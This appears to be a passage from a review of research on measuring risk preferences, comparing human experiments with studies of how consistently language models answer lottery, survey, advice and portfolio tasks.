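The coin-toss task is an investment game with a slightly better return and only five permitted stakes. If a participant starts with €4, stakes m euros and gets back three times the stake when she wins, she ends up with 4 + 2m euros after a win and 4 − m after a loss. Stakes of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 euros produce the five coin tosses in the previous section, from a certain €4 to an even chance of €12 or nothing. Both tasks have even odds, a sure option and a limit on how much risk a person can take.

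The agreement shows that people didn't answer at random and that they mostly kept the same ranking by risk preference when the presentation changed. It is much weaker evidence that they would rank the same way in a bomb task, where the probability changes with every box.

### Four explanations

The explanation most favorable to the standard theory is that each person has one risk preference and every task measures it with noise. People misread a row, lose concentration or press "Stop" a second late. If so, scores from the same task should disagree almost as much as scores from different tasks, and correlations between tasks should approach 1 once researchers correct for the noise.

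Slovic raised another possibility in 1964, writing that risk taking "may not be as conceptually unitary as many psychologists would like to believe". People may have several risk preferences, such as one for investments and another for physical danger, and each could be perfectly stable. Repeating a task would then give the same result each time, and correcting for noise would raise the correlations between related tasks but leave unrelated tasks weakly correlated.

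Lichtenstein and Slovic came to believe that people often construct a preference while answering. If so, irrelevant features of the question, such as whether people must name a price or make a choice, should shift answers in a predictable direction. People could still give the same answer to the same question a month later, because the same features would affect them again. Correlations alone therefore make it hard to distinguish constructed preferences from several stable ones. Preference reversals help because the choice and pricing tasks use the same bets and stakes, so people are unlikely to have a different stable preference for each task.

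The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people have underlying preferences but have to discover them. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, summarize this discovered preference hypothesis as saying that people make unstable, short-sighted choices in an unfamiliar task, then more stable ones with incentives and feedback. If this is right, the risk preferences people show should differ most between tasks when they are beginners, and differ less as they gain experience.

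More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A person might form her preferences about a list of lotteries only when asked, already know exactly how she feels about motorcycles, and make careless mistakes when answering questions about either.

### How noise weakens a correlation

If the noise in two tasks is unrelated, the correlation that a researcher observes is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

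Suppose the preferences behind two tasks have a correlation of 0.6 and each task has a reliability of 0.5. The researcher will observe a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3. Someone who doesn't know about the measurement noise would conclude that the tasks have little in common.

A larger sample makes the estimate of 0.3 more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 0.6. *How serious is the measurement error problem in risk aversion tasks* describes the same problem when researchers use a risk score to predict something else. In its simulations, noise cut the estimated effect of risk attitude to about half its true size, however many people took part.

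The formula also gives the highest correlation that noisy measures could reach if they all captured the same preference. With the average reliabilities from Bagaïni and colleagues, the limit is 0.25 for two behavioural tasks, and the observed average was 0.20. For two self-ratings, the limit is 0.61, and the observed average was 0.41. For a task and a self-rating, the limit is √(0.25 × 0.61), or 0.39, but the observed correlations were around 0.1 or lower. These comparisons are rough because the averages come from different sets of measures, but they suggest that noise could account for much of the disagreement among behavioural tasks and not for the low correlations between tasks and self-ratings.

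Bagaïni and colleagues are more sceptical about noise. In their analysis, reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed, far less than whether the two measures were of the same type or concerned the same area of life. The two results are compatible, because a collection that covers smoking, driving and the stock market will include many pairs of reliable measures of unrelated things, so reliability will predict agreement poorly. Reliability could still matter a great deal among tasks that are all about money.

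### Correcting for noise

Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed a correction that requires each person to do two versions of every task. If the noise in the two versions is independent, whatever the scores have in common must come from the person. In simplified form, the corrected correlation is

cov(A, B) / √(cov(A₁, A₂) × cov(B₁, B₂))

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two scores vary together, and A₁ and A₂ are the two versions of task A. An ordinary correlation divides by the full variation in each score, noise included. This one divides only by the part that shows up twice. In the example above, with each score's total variation set to 1, the covariance between the tasks is 0.3 and the covariance between two versions of the same task is 0.5, so the formula recovers the true 0.6.

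Gillen and colleagues applied their method to 819 students who had played the investment game, chosen among coin tosses, filled in a certainty-equivalent list and rated their own willingness to take risks. *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods* (Bokern, Linde and colleagues, 2023) reports that the correlations between these measures rose from 0.13–0.47 to 0.19–0.71.

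Bokern and colleagues then applied the correction to data from 4,282 Dutch employees and self-employed people. Participants completed three lottery lists and a task in which they divided money between earlier and later payments, with a one-in-five chance of being paid for a decision. They also rated their willingness to take risks in general and with their health, finances and career.

| Measures compared | Correlations before correction | Correlations after correction |
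|---|---|---|
| Two behavioural tasks | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.88 |
| Two self-ratings | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
| A behavioural task and a self-rating | 0.09 to 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.39 |

Noise hides a lot of agreement, so a raw correlation of 0.3 between two lotteries doesn't show that risk preferences do not exist. But if the measures all reflected a single preference plus noise, the corrected correlations should all be near 1, and most of these ranges start far below that. The highest correlation between a behavioural task and a self-rating was only 0.39. Some of the agreement among tasks may also come from their shared format, since three of the four were lottery lists.

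Other population studies support that suspicion. Bokern and colleagues describe a British sample of 661 people in which two lottery lists with different stakes had a correlation of 0.67, while tasks of different kinds had correlations of only 0.12 to 0.19. Among 760 rural households in Thailand, the correlation was 0.44 between two versions of the coin-toss task and 0.03 to 0.10 between different tasks. If we treat 0.67 and 0.44 as the reliabilities of a lottery list and a coin-toss task, one shared preference would produce a correlation of about 0.54 between them, far higher than the correlations observed between different tasks.

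The correction can also leave habits in the measure of risk preference, because it removes only noise that differs between the two versions. A person who misunderstands lottery lists, or who always switches in the middle, will do so both times, and this will be counted as part of her risk preference. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that people with better working memory and number skills consistently rated themselves as slightly more willing to take risks. Behavioural tasks showed no such link on average, but the results differed widely from task to task, and the researchers traced the differences to how each task lays out its options. People who struggle with numbers may therefore appear cautious in one task and risk-seeking in another for reasons that have little to do with risk.

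### Mistakes, intentions and practice

If disagreement between tasks came from confusion, people who understood the tasks better should be more consistent. Holzmeister and Stefan tested their students' number skills and how well they understood each task. Neither correlated significantly with how often a student's answers fitted a single r.

After each task, the researchers also asked the students to rate how risky their decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings closely followed the differences in r, with higher ratings in the tasks where the group had taken more risk. Holzmeister and Stefan argue that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that each student has one stable preference and all the tasks measure it. If so, students who didn't notice that they were taking different risks should have given similar ratings, and students who did notice would have to be deliberately acting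 against their own preferences.

The ratings are good evidence that the students could tell how risky their choices were, but they don't quite establish that the students meant to take different risks. Each student gave the rating while looking at the decision she had just made. Someone who collected 65 boxes through inattention could still see that number on the screen and correctly call it risky. A better test is whether people want to change their answers, and Holzmeister and Stefan cite an experiment in which only about 13% did when given the chance.

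Goossens and colleagues took nearly the opposite view, suggesting that their pension fund members may have been confused or may not have known their own preferences. The members were even less consistent than the students, and a simulation in which half of the choices in each task were random produced about the same amount of inconsistency. Random answering is therefore enough to explain the data, but other processes could produce the same figure, including two stable preferences that happen to be unrelated. The members also completed the survey in a median of five minutes and were not paid for their answers, so confusion is more plausible in this survey than in the Innsbruck laboratory.

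Economists have no agreed method for separating mistakes from preferences. *When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of identifying risky choices that people could improve on. One looks for specific misconceptions, another uses people's stated confidence, and the third checks whether the same pattern appears in a related problem where it is objectively wrong. The methods flagged different choices and implied conflicting accounts of people's real risk preferences.

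Practice can help with this problem, because under Plott's hypothesis people correct their own mistakes. Caferra and colleagues had 97 students in Bari make a choice, practise the same task for 24 rounds with real dice, and then choose again. They tested two sets of coin tosses and two lottery lists. They found no systematic shift between the first and final choices in three of the four tasks, and a marginal shift in the five coin tosses. Students who had made errors while practising with the lists were more likely to become more risk averse, which suggests that some of the change came from difficulty with the task rather than self-discovery.

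This is a weak test of Plott's idea. Only about 40 students provided usable data for each task, and the practice rounds were unpaid, although Plott expected incentives to matter. Individual students also changed their choices in both directions, which could reflect learning or noise. A better test would train people on two different tasks and see whether the correlation between their answers on the two rises. It should rise if people are discovering a single preference, but if they are only getting used to each task, their answers within each could become steadier without the correlation rising.

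## Whether different risk tasks agree about the same model

Two large studies gave each language model several risk tasks, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, tested 50 models and concluded that each has a "remarkably stable" risk persona. Fish and colleagues tested 54 models and found that a model's choices between lotteries did not predict its survey answers or the advice it gives.

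### Five tasks and a "risk persona"

Ouyang and colleagues gave each model five tasks, 100 times each. In the first, the model picked a label for itself: risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. In the second, it rated its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The third was an investment game with $10, in which the model had a 33% chance of winning two and a half times its stake and otherwise lost the stake. In the fourth, it chose among six coin tosses, from a guaranteed $28 to an even chance of $2 or $70. In the fifth, it divided $100 between a stock market fund and a Treasury bond.

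The main evidence for stability comes from repeating the last three tasks with amounts 10 and 100 times larger. The researchers ranked the models from most cautious to boldest each time and calculated R², the share of the variation in the new ranking that the original ranking accounts for. For the 10-fold and 100-fold increases respectively, R² was 0.73 and 0.95 for the fund, 0.64 and 0.45 for the coin tosses, and 0.46 and 0.51 for the investment game. These values correspond to correlations of 0.67 to 0.97, far higher than most correlations between different tasks in people. But only the amounts changed, and a model that always invests half of its money would keep its place in the ranking whatever its attitude to risk. This is therefore closer to a test of each task's reliability than of agreement between tasks.

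The researchers also tested whether the labels predicted answers in the other four tasks. In every task, at least one label had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. But "risk-loving" predicted boldness only in the self-rating and the investment game, and "risk-averse" clearly predicted caution only in the coin tosses and the fund. A model that always called itself risk averse put about 1.6 points less into the fund, on a 10-point scale, than one that always called itself risk neutral.

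Ouyang and colleagues don't report how closely the tasks agreed, but one can calculate it from their published average scores. The correlations between the four numerical tasks range from −0.06 to 0.31, with a mean of about 0.14. Among Holzmeister and Stefan's students, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.37. The models' lowest correlation is between the investment game and the coin tosses, which agreed fairly well in a large experiment with people.

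Random noise is a common explanation for low correlations between tasks in people, who usually do each task once. It explains much less here, because each score is an average of 100 answers. It is more plausible that some models misunderstood the tasks, since many of the 50 were small and some are now several years old. Yi-6B-Chat invested $7.48 on average, with a standard deviation of $6.46. If all its answers had been between $0 and $10, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about $4.40, so either the model invested more than the $10 it had or the table contains a mistake. Two Llama models of different sizes also have identical averages and standard deviations in three tasks, which looks like a copying error.

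The wording of the investment game may also have distorted the results. If "two and a half times" the stake is paid on top of the stake, each dollar invested gains about 16 cents on average. If it includes the stake, each dollar loses about 18 cents. A model that maximizes its average payoff should therefore invest everything on the first reading and nothing on the second. OpenAI's o1-preview invested $4.10 on average with a standard deviation of $4.85, almost the highest possible for that average, so nearly all its answers must have been close to $0 or $10. The model may have done the same calculation each time but read the question in two different ways, in which case its average is not evidence of moderate caution.

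### Alignment tuning and caution

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a model's attitude to risk changes after alignment tuning, which is further training meant to make the model harmless, helpful and honest. They tuned five models on 178 example questions with good and bad answers. For Mistral-7B, which had the weakest safeguards before tuning, they made one version for each goal and one for all three.

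| Task | Before tuning | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating (0 to 10) | 6.28 | 6.27 | 7.02 | 6.03 | 4.05 |
| Amount invested out of $10 | 5.65 | 3.62 | 4.71 | 3.77 | 1.05 |
| Coin toss (1 is safest, 6 is riskiest) | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Share in the fund (0 to 10) | 5.84 | 5.40 | 6.92 | 6.26 | 3.49 |

The version tuned for all three goals was more cautious in every task. A 10% rise in the score on a test of ethical answers went with a 2% to 8% fall in risk taking, depending on the task. That estimate comes from only five models, and GPT-4o, which was already strongly aligned, hardly changed on either measure.

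The versions tuned for one goal are harder to explain with a single risk persona. Each called itself risk averse in all 100 answers, while the original did so less than half the time. However, the version tuned for helpfulness also rated itself more willing to take risks than the original did and put more money into the fund, but chose much safer coin tosses. If tuning had shifted one underlying preference, results on all the tasks should have moved in the same direction.

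The researchers then told each version to be risk loving, risk neutral or risk averse. The version tuned for all three goals invested nothing and chose the second-safest coin toss under each instruction. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as a lasting bias towards caution that prompts cannot easily override. But a model told to be risk averse should have good reason to take the certain $28, and this one never did. Tuning may have left it with fixed answers to these two tasks. Its self-rating still followed the instructions, falling from 6.22 when it was told to be risk loving to 4.08 when it was told to be risk averse.

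### Surveys, lotteries and requests for advice

To compare different kinds of risk task, Fish and colleagues tested 54 models released by six companies between January 2025 and July 2026, along with 547 people. The models answered DOSPERT and a second survey with 53 questions about risk. They also faced small lotteries with a prize of $10 and large ones with prizes from $1,000 to $1 billion. For the large lotteries, the researchers subtracted the average payoff from the certainty equivalent and divided the result by the average payoff. A score of −0.40 means that a model would accept a sure sum 40% below the gamble's average payoff.

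The third kind of task used dilemmas that people had written themselves. One person was thinking of paying to train for a new career, and worried about wasting money and affecting his wife. There were 508 dilemmas from participants in the experiment and another 26 from public chat logs. The researchers measured two things:

- For *written advice*, each model replied to the dilemmas, and another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged which of two replies was riskier. A statistical model turned these comparisons into scores, so that a larger gap between two models means that the judge more often found one of them riskier.
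- For *rated advice*, each model compared a reply from Grok 4.20, which tends to give bold advice, with one from the more cautious GPT-5.6 Terra. Its score is how strongly it preferred Grok's.

The judge matched people's verdicts exactly in 66% of cases, against 39% expected by chance. Two other judges ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.96. The ranking therefore hardly depends on which model is the judge, although all three could differ from people in the same way when assessing riskiness.

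Only 29 of the 54 models passed the researchers' tests of competence and reliability. The published scores of these 29 give the following correlations, using the dilemmas from the experiment:

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The two surveys | 0.80 |
| DOSPERT and rated advice | 0.53 |
| DOSPERT and written advice | 0.40 |
| Small and large lotteries | 0.17 |
| DOSPERT and large lotteries | 0.04 |

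Fish and colleagues report that tasks of the same kind agree most, surveys agree less with advice, and lotteries agree with neither. A model's survey answers significantly predicted how risky its advice was and which advice it preferred, but its lottery choices predicted neither. In people, the DOSPERT survey also predicted which advice they preferred, but nothing predicted the advice they wrote. The disagreement between surveys and lotteries resembles what Frey and colleagues found in people.

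The link between DOSPERT and rated advice was much stronger in models (0.53) than in people (about 0.13). Some of this difference arises because each person rated replies to only two dilemmas, while each model rated replies to all 508. But the slope was also about three times as steep for models, and noise in the ratings doesn't systematically lower the slope.

The practical effect on written advice was modest. In a separate regression, a model that scored one point higher on DOSPERT recommended the riskier option about 5 percentage points more often. The highest and lowest scores among the 29 models were only 1.3 points apart, so the predicted difference between those two models is 6 or 7 percentage points.

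Models from the same company also tend to resemble each other, so 29 models provide less evidence than 29 unrelated ones would. Claude models, for example, cluster near the top on both DOSPERT and rated advice. Subtracting each company's average from its models' scores lowers the correlation between DOSPERT and rated advice from 0.53 to about 0.09. For written advice, the correlation falls only from 0.40 to about 0.34. Models from one company differ less from each other, which makes any link harder to detect, but the survey seems better at predicting which companies' models prefer bold advice than which models within a company do.

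The researchers also tested seven newer models to see whether the survey would predict their advice. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed the tests of competence and reliability. The other five (two versions of GPT-6.1, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) fell "loosely" near the line the researchers had fitted to the original 29 models. This is a fair test because none of the five had influenced that line, but all five came from companies already in the sample.

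### Bold in surveys, cautious in lotteries

A model's rank can change from one kind of risk task to another. Claude Opus 5 had the fourth-highest DOSPERT score of the 29 models and the highest score on the other survey, but it was the third most cautious in the large lotteries, with a certainty equivalent 43% below the average payoff. Most Claude models showed the same pattern. Grok 4.20 was bold in both kinds of task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was cautious in both.

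Opus 5 was bold only by the standards of language models. Its DOSPERT score was 3.08, compared with an average of 2.67 for the 29 models and 3.03 for humans. The survey asked how likely each model would be to go whitewater rafting at high water, on a scale of 1 to 7. Opus 5 answered 5, explaining that a guided trip would be "thrilling rather than reckless". Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 1, citing its programming and lack of physical skill.

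Fish and colleagues suggest that Claude's survey score reflects openness to experience, while its lottery score reflects aversion to financial risk. This explanation is plausible for rafting, but it can't be complete, because they got similar results using only the financial questions in DOSPERT. The instructions may also matter, since Claude was advising a user only in the lotteries. Asking Opus 5 what it would choose for itself in the same lotteries could test this.

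### Agreement by calculation

A model can look consistent across risk tasks because it does the same calculation in each. If it always picks the option with the highest average payoff, it will stop at 50 boxes in the bomb task, switch at the risk-neutral row in a lottery list, and invest everything in an investment game with a favourable return. These answers all fit an r of 1, so the tasks will agree even if the model treats them as exercises with a correct answer.

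Fish and colleagues found that models often treated the small lotteries this way. Fourteen of the 29 scored exactly −0.017, the result of maximizing the average payoff. The score is slightly below zero because of a tie. A 50% chance of $10 is worth exactly $5 on average, and a model that takes the sure $5 seems to have switched somewhere between $4 and $5. If the researchers record this as $4.50, the score for that lottery is −0.05, and the average over the three lotteries is −0.017. People's scores varied about ten times as much as the models'.

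The 14 models with identical scores differed widely in the large lotteries, from −0.05 (Grok 4.3) to −0.44 (Claude Opus 4.8). Fish and colleagues found that stakes of at least $1,000 were necessary to separate the models. People also become more cautious as real stakes rise, so this change doesn't show that either score is wrong. But agreement among small-stakes tasks does little to predict what a model will recommend when the sums are large.

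Calculation also seems to explain why newer models look more consistent. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game and a sure amount. The average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which is the risk-neutral value in their test. They conclude that recent models are steadier because these models more often maximize expected value, and that many ignore details such as the type of payoff or whether a choice is legal. Claude Opus 5 was the exception among the leading models, as it was more risk-averse and more sensitive to context. Hartley, Hamill and colleagues, in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, likewise describe most of the models they tested as "risk-neutral rational agents".

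GPT-5.6 Sol is risk neutral in one set of gambles and markedly cautious in another. Mikaelson and colleagues, who used only even odds, describe it as one of the models that treat every scenario as purely numerical. But in the large lotteries of Fish and colleagues, which included 1% chances of enormous prizes, its certainty equivalent was 39% below the average payoff. If the model had maximized the average payoff everywhere, that could count as a preference, and "risk neutral" would describe its choices accurately whether they came from a taste for risk or a habit of doing arithmetic.

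The bomb task has the same weakness. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues used it in 2024 in an early comparison of ChatGPT with people. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) reproduces their description of it as a game about risk aversion. But in *BehaviorBench* (2026), a later collection of tests, the model names a single number and earns one point per box, so it can use school algebra to work out that 50 is best.

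*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the bomb task and several other games. In about half of the games, the models' answers changed significantly when they chose from a list of options instead of answering freely. In the bomb task, an answer of 50 is as ambiguous for a model as for a person, because it could come from a calculation or from a habit of picking the middle. Neither explains a more cautious answer, so that would be more informative. Learning whether it reflected general caution would require comparing the same models on other risk tasks, and four models are too few for a useful correlation.

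### The 25 excluded models

Fish and colleagues excluded almost half of their models before calculating any correlations. They kept only models that correctly answered at least 95% of a set of questions about risky choices. A model also had to give similar answers in all three kinds of task when asked the same question repeatedly. In the lotteries, it had to switch almost cleanly from the gamble to the sure sum as that sum rose.

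Such a filter is useful because choosers who answer at random still get a risk score, and including them would make it hard to tell disagreement between tasks from confusion. Ouyang and colleagues applied no comparable filter to their 50 models, which let through results such as the impossible spread of Yi-6B-Chat's investments. The researchers who used the filter also excluded 30% to 40% of the people in their two experiments, so they weren't unusually strict with models.

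The filter may still have affected the results. The competence questions include computing and maximizing expected utility, so they favour models skilled at the calculations that make small lotteries uninformative. The reliability rules could also remove a model whose answers vary only because it is nearly indifferent between the options.

The exclusions also affected some companies more than others. All three of xAI's models and seven of Anthropic's nine stayed in, but only three of the 15 from DeepSeek and Moonshot did. The finding that surveys predict advice therefore applies mainly to American models that give steady answers. The researchers acknowledge that there is no standard cutoff and say they chose lenient ones. They also found that more capable models gave more coherent answers, so fewer future models may be excluded. That would make the result more useful for new models, but we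 still don't know whether surveys would have predicted the advice of the 25 that were left out.

### Similar tasks and different kinds of task

Much of the conflict between the two studies arises because they compared different tasks. Ouyang and colleagues got their highest figures by comparing a task with the same task at larger stakes, while Fish and colleagues found no agreement between lotteries and surveys. A model could easily fit both findings by keeping its rank in an investment game as the amounts grow but ranking quite differently in a survey.

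Some disagreement remains even among tasks about money. The average correlation was about 0.14 across the four numerical tasks in one study, and 0.17 between small and large lotteries in the other. A model's description of itself predicted its financial choices to some extent in the first study, which used labels, but not in the second, which used DOSPERT. One reason may be that Ouyang and colleagues defined each label by how the chooser would decide between certain and uncertain outcomes, so choosing a label was almost like answering a lottery question in words. They also used older models and told them to reply with only a number or an option, which gave the models less opportunity to calculate.

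A third study suggests that a shared format can matter more than a shared subject. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models steer a drone, assess patients in an emergency department and invest money. In each task, the model first judged how dangerous the situation was and then chose an action on a five-step scale of caution. The researchers measured how boldly each model acted at a given level of perceived danger, so a model that misjudged the danger would not automatically look reckless. Five of the six models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two.

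Five identical rankings are unlikely to be a coincidence, even though the researchers removed Grok 4 after seeing the results. But every task asked the model to judge a danger and then choose from the same kind of scale, so a model that habitually chose the second-safest option would keep its rank whether it was flying a drone or buying shares. The study therefore shows that a tendency can carry over to very different subjects, but not that it would carry over to a different kind of task, such as a lottery or a request for advice.

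Researchers can also look inside a model for a common cause of its survey answers and its choices. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with four small open models in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They used steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it answers. If one disposition governs both answers and choices, a pattern that makes a model describe itself as bold should also make it act boldly.

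Patterns based on descriptions of risk takers or of personality types changed survey answers by more than random patterns did in 31 of 40 tests, but never changed behaviour in a card game or a balloon task. Patterns based on a model's own choices changed its behaviour in all 16 tests and had little effect on the surveys. Both games require the player to decide how long to keep taking risks, yet a pattern from one kept only 7% of its effect in the other. These four models showed no sign of a single internal setting for risk that all the tasks measured, though larger models may be organized differently.

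## Consistency of choices within a single task

A model whose lottery choices don't predict its survey answers may still be consistent within each task. Researchers test this by asking the model hundreds or thousands of questions of one kind and checking whether a single ordering of the options explains the answers. The fit is often very good, and some researchers conclude from this that models have values of their own.

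### From pairwise choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and the models could answer only "A" or "B" (a forced choice). They asked each question in both orders, ten times per order. The answers had no consequences, so these are stated preferences.

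The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about. The researchers therefore began with a random selection of pairs and calculated provisional utilities. They then focused on pairs whose outcomes had similar utilities and had appeared in few comparisons.

To calculate the utilities, they used a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher draw, so the probability of choosing x over y is

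P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1.0, a horse has a mean of 0.5, and both have a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(0.5), so the model should pick the kayak 69% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match all the observed choices.

Once researchers have estimated a utility for every outcome, they can calculate trade-offs that they never asked the model about. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to GPT-4o's utilities for saving different numbers of lives in different countries, and concluded that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. That conclusion depends on the estimated utilities being accurate.

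### Fewer cycles in more capable models

A model's choices form a cycle if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cyclic. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the figure was below 1%. The researchers also fitted utilities to the choices in some of the pairs and used them to predict the choices in the rest. These predictions were more accurate for models that scored higher on a general-knowledge exam. More capable models also came closer to following expected utility theory when they valued gambles. The researchers concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

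*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reproduces the good fit by repeating the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9%.

The link with capability is less certain. Wang and colleagues, who required 20 models to carry out the tasks they picked, also found fewer cycles in more capable models. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67. It weakened only slightly, to −0.60, after the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured one position in the list. But when the models chose between professional work tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of −0.25, which was not statistically significant. More capable models may therefore appear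 more coherent partly because they are less likely to pick "A" or "B" regardless of the content.

### Token scores as utilities

Thurstone's bell curves are an assumption about why choices vary. Buchanan and Foster show that no such assumption is needed for a single-token answer, because softmax, the formula that turns token scores into probabilities, is already a random utility model.

Suppose each token i has a fixed score uᵢ and a total utility of uᵢ + τεᵢ, where τ is the temperature and εᵢ is random noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution. In this distribution, the probability of a draw below z is exp(−e^(−z)). The model outputs the token with the highest total utility.

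If token i's noise happens to be ε, it beats token j whenever εⱼ is below ε + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ. The draws are independent, so the probability that it beats every other token is the product of

exp(−e^(−ε) × e^((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ))

over all the other tokens j. To get the overall probability, one multiplies this product by the density of ε, which is e^(−ε) × exp(−e^(−ε)), and integrates over all values of ε. Substituting t = e^(−ε) reduces the whole expression to

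P(i) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−Kt) dt = 1/K, where K = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)

The sum now includes token i itself. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(uᵢ/τ) gives exactly the softmax formula.

Researchers can therefore treat the scores for "A" and "B" as utilities. Only the difference between them matters, since adding the same amount to every score changes nothing.

However, the proof also applies when a model picks the next word of a recipe, so it doesn't show that the model has preferences. Within one prompt, the scores always give a transitive ranking, because any list of numbers does. A stable ordering also requires scores from different prompts to be consistent with each other.

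### Six tests with portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and seven open models. Each question offered two investment portfolios, described by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary). The model had to answer with one letter, without reasoning first. The researchers ran six tests, in which a score of 1 meant perfect consistency.

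| Test | What a consistent chooser does | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Gives only the permitted letters | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Gives two identical portfolios equal probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for every model |
| Transitivity | Prefers X to Z if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z | 0.857 to 1.000 |
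| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 for every model |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between X and Y when a clearly worse Z joins the list | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The perfect scores for monotonicity show that the models read the numbers correctly, but the test involves no trade-off between risk and return. Transitivity is a more demanding test. The lowest score, from Claude 4.5 Haiku, means that one in seven chains of preferences failed. This measure counts only cases where the first two answers form a chain, so coin flips would fail half the time, and the scores can't be compared with the 25% benchmark for cycles.

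Every model had trouble with independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a model chooses X over Y at odds of two to one, adding a third portfolio that is worse than both should not change those odds. The score for one comparison is 2/(1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the log odds. A score of 0.920 means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2. A score of 0.122, the average for Gemma 4 31B, means a factor of about 15, enough to turn an even split into 94% against 6%. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ordering is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not. This matters for any argument that relies on the size of a utility difference, such as the calculation about American and Japanese lives.

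### Position bias

The reflexivity test offers the same portfolio twice, as A and as B. Nine of the twelve models gave one letter more than 95% of the probability on average. To remove this bias, Buchanan and Foster asked every question in both orders and compared the scores.

Suppose portfolio X is option A, portfolio Y is option B, and the score of "A" is higher by 2.0. At a temperature of 1, the model picks X 88% of the time. When the portfolios swap places, "A" is still ahead, by 1.2, although it now stands for Y. If the first position adds the same bonus in both orders, then

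bonus + preference for X = 2.0

bonus − preference for X = 1.2

The bonus is 1.6 and the preference for X is only 0.4. Without the bonus, the model would pick X 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues averaged the choices instead of the scores. In this example, their method would average 88% in one order and 23% in the other, giving 56%.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that when a model answers "A" regardless of the order of the options, it may be expressing indifference, since a forced choice has no separate answer for that. When they offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

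Buchanan and Foster's results fit this account. Across the seven open models, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was clearly better. It decided 14% of choices that involved a trade-off between risk and return, and 42% of choices between portfolios with roughly equal utility. But a small, constant pull towards one position would produce the same pattern without expressing anything, because it could only change close decisions. The explanation makes little difference to an investor, because in 14% of the trade-offs the portfolio she got would still depend on which one she had listed first.

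How coherent a model looks depends partly on how researchers handle position bias. If they average over both orders of the options, a model that always says "A" appears indifferent between everything. Wang and colleagues did not remove position bias when they counted cycles, because they considered intransitive choices incoherent whatever the cause.

When Buchanan and Foster let four small open models explain their thinking before answering, the estimated position bias grew in all four, and in one it switched to the other position.

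### A measured and an installed attitude to risk

To estimate risk aversion from the portfolio choices, Buchanan and Foster assumed the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is now the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more risk aversion. Take a safe portfolio with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 12% and 35%. The chooser is indifferent when β is 6/1,233, or about 0.0049. Qwen 3 8B, with a β of 0.003, should take the risky portfolio, and Ministral 3 8B, with 0.011, should take the safe one.

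All twelve models had a positive β. This seems to conflict with Mikaelson and colleagues' finding that many recent models are close to risk neutral in simple gambles. The two studies mostly tested different models, but the question format may matter too. A question about a portfolio's standard deviation resembles one in a finance textbook, where the usual advice is to demand a higher return for more risk.

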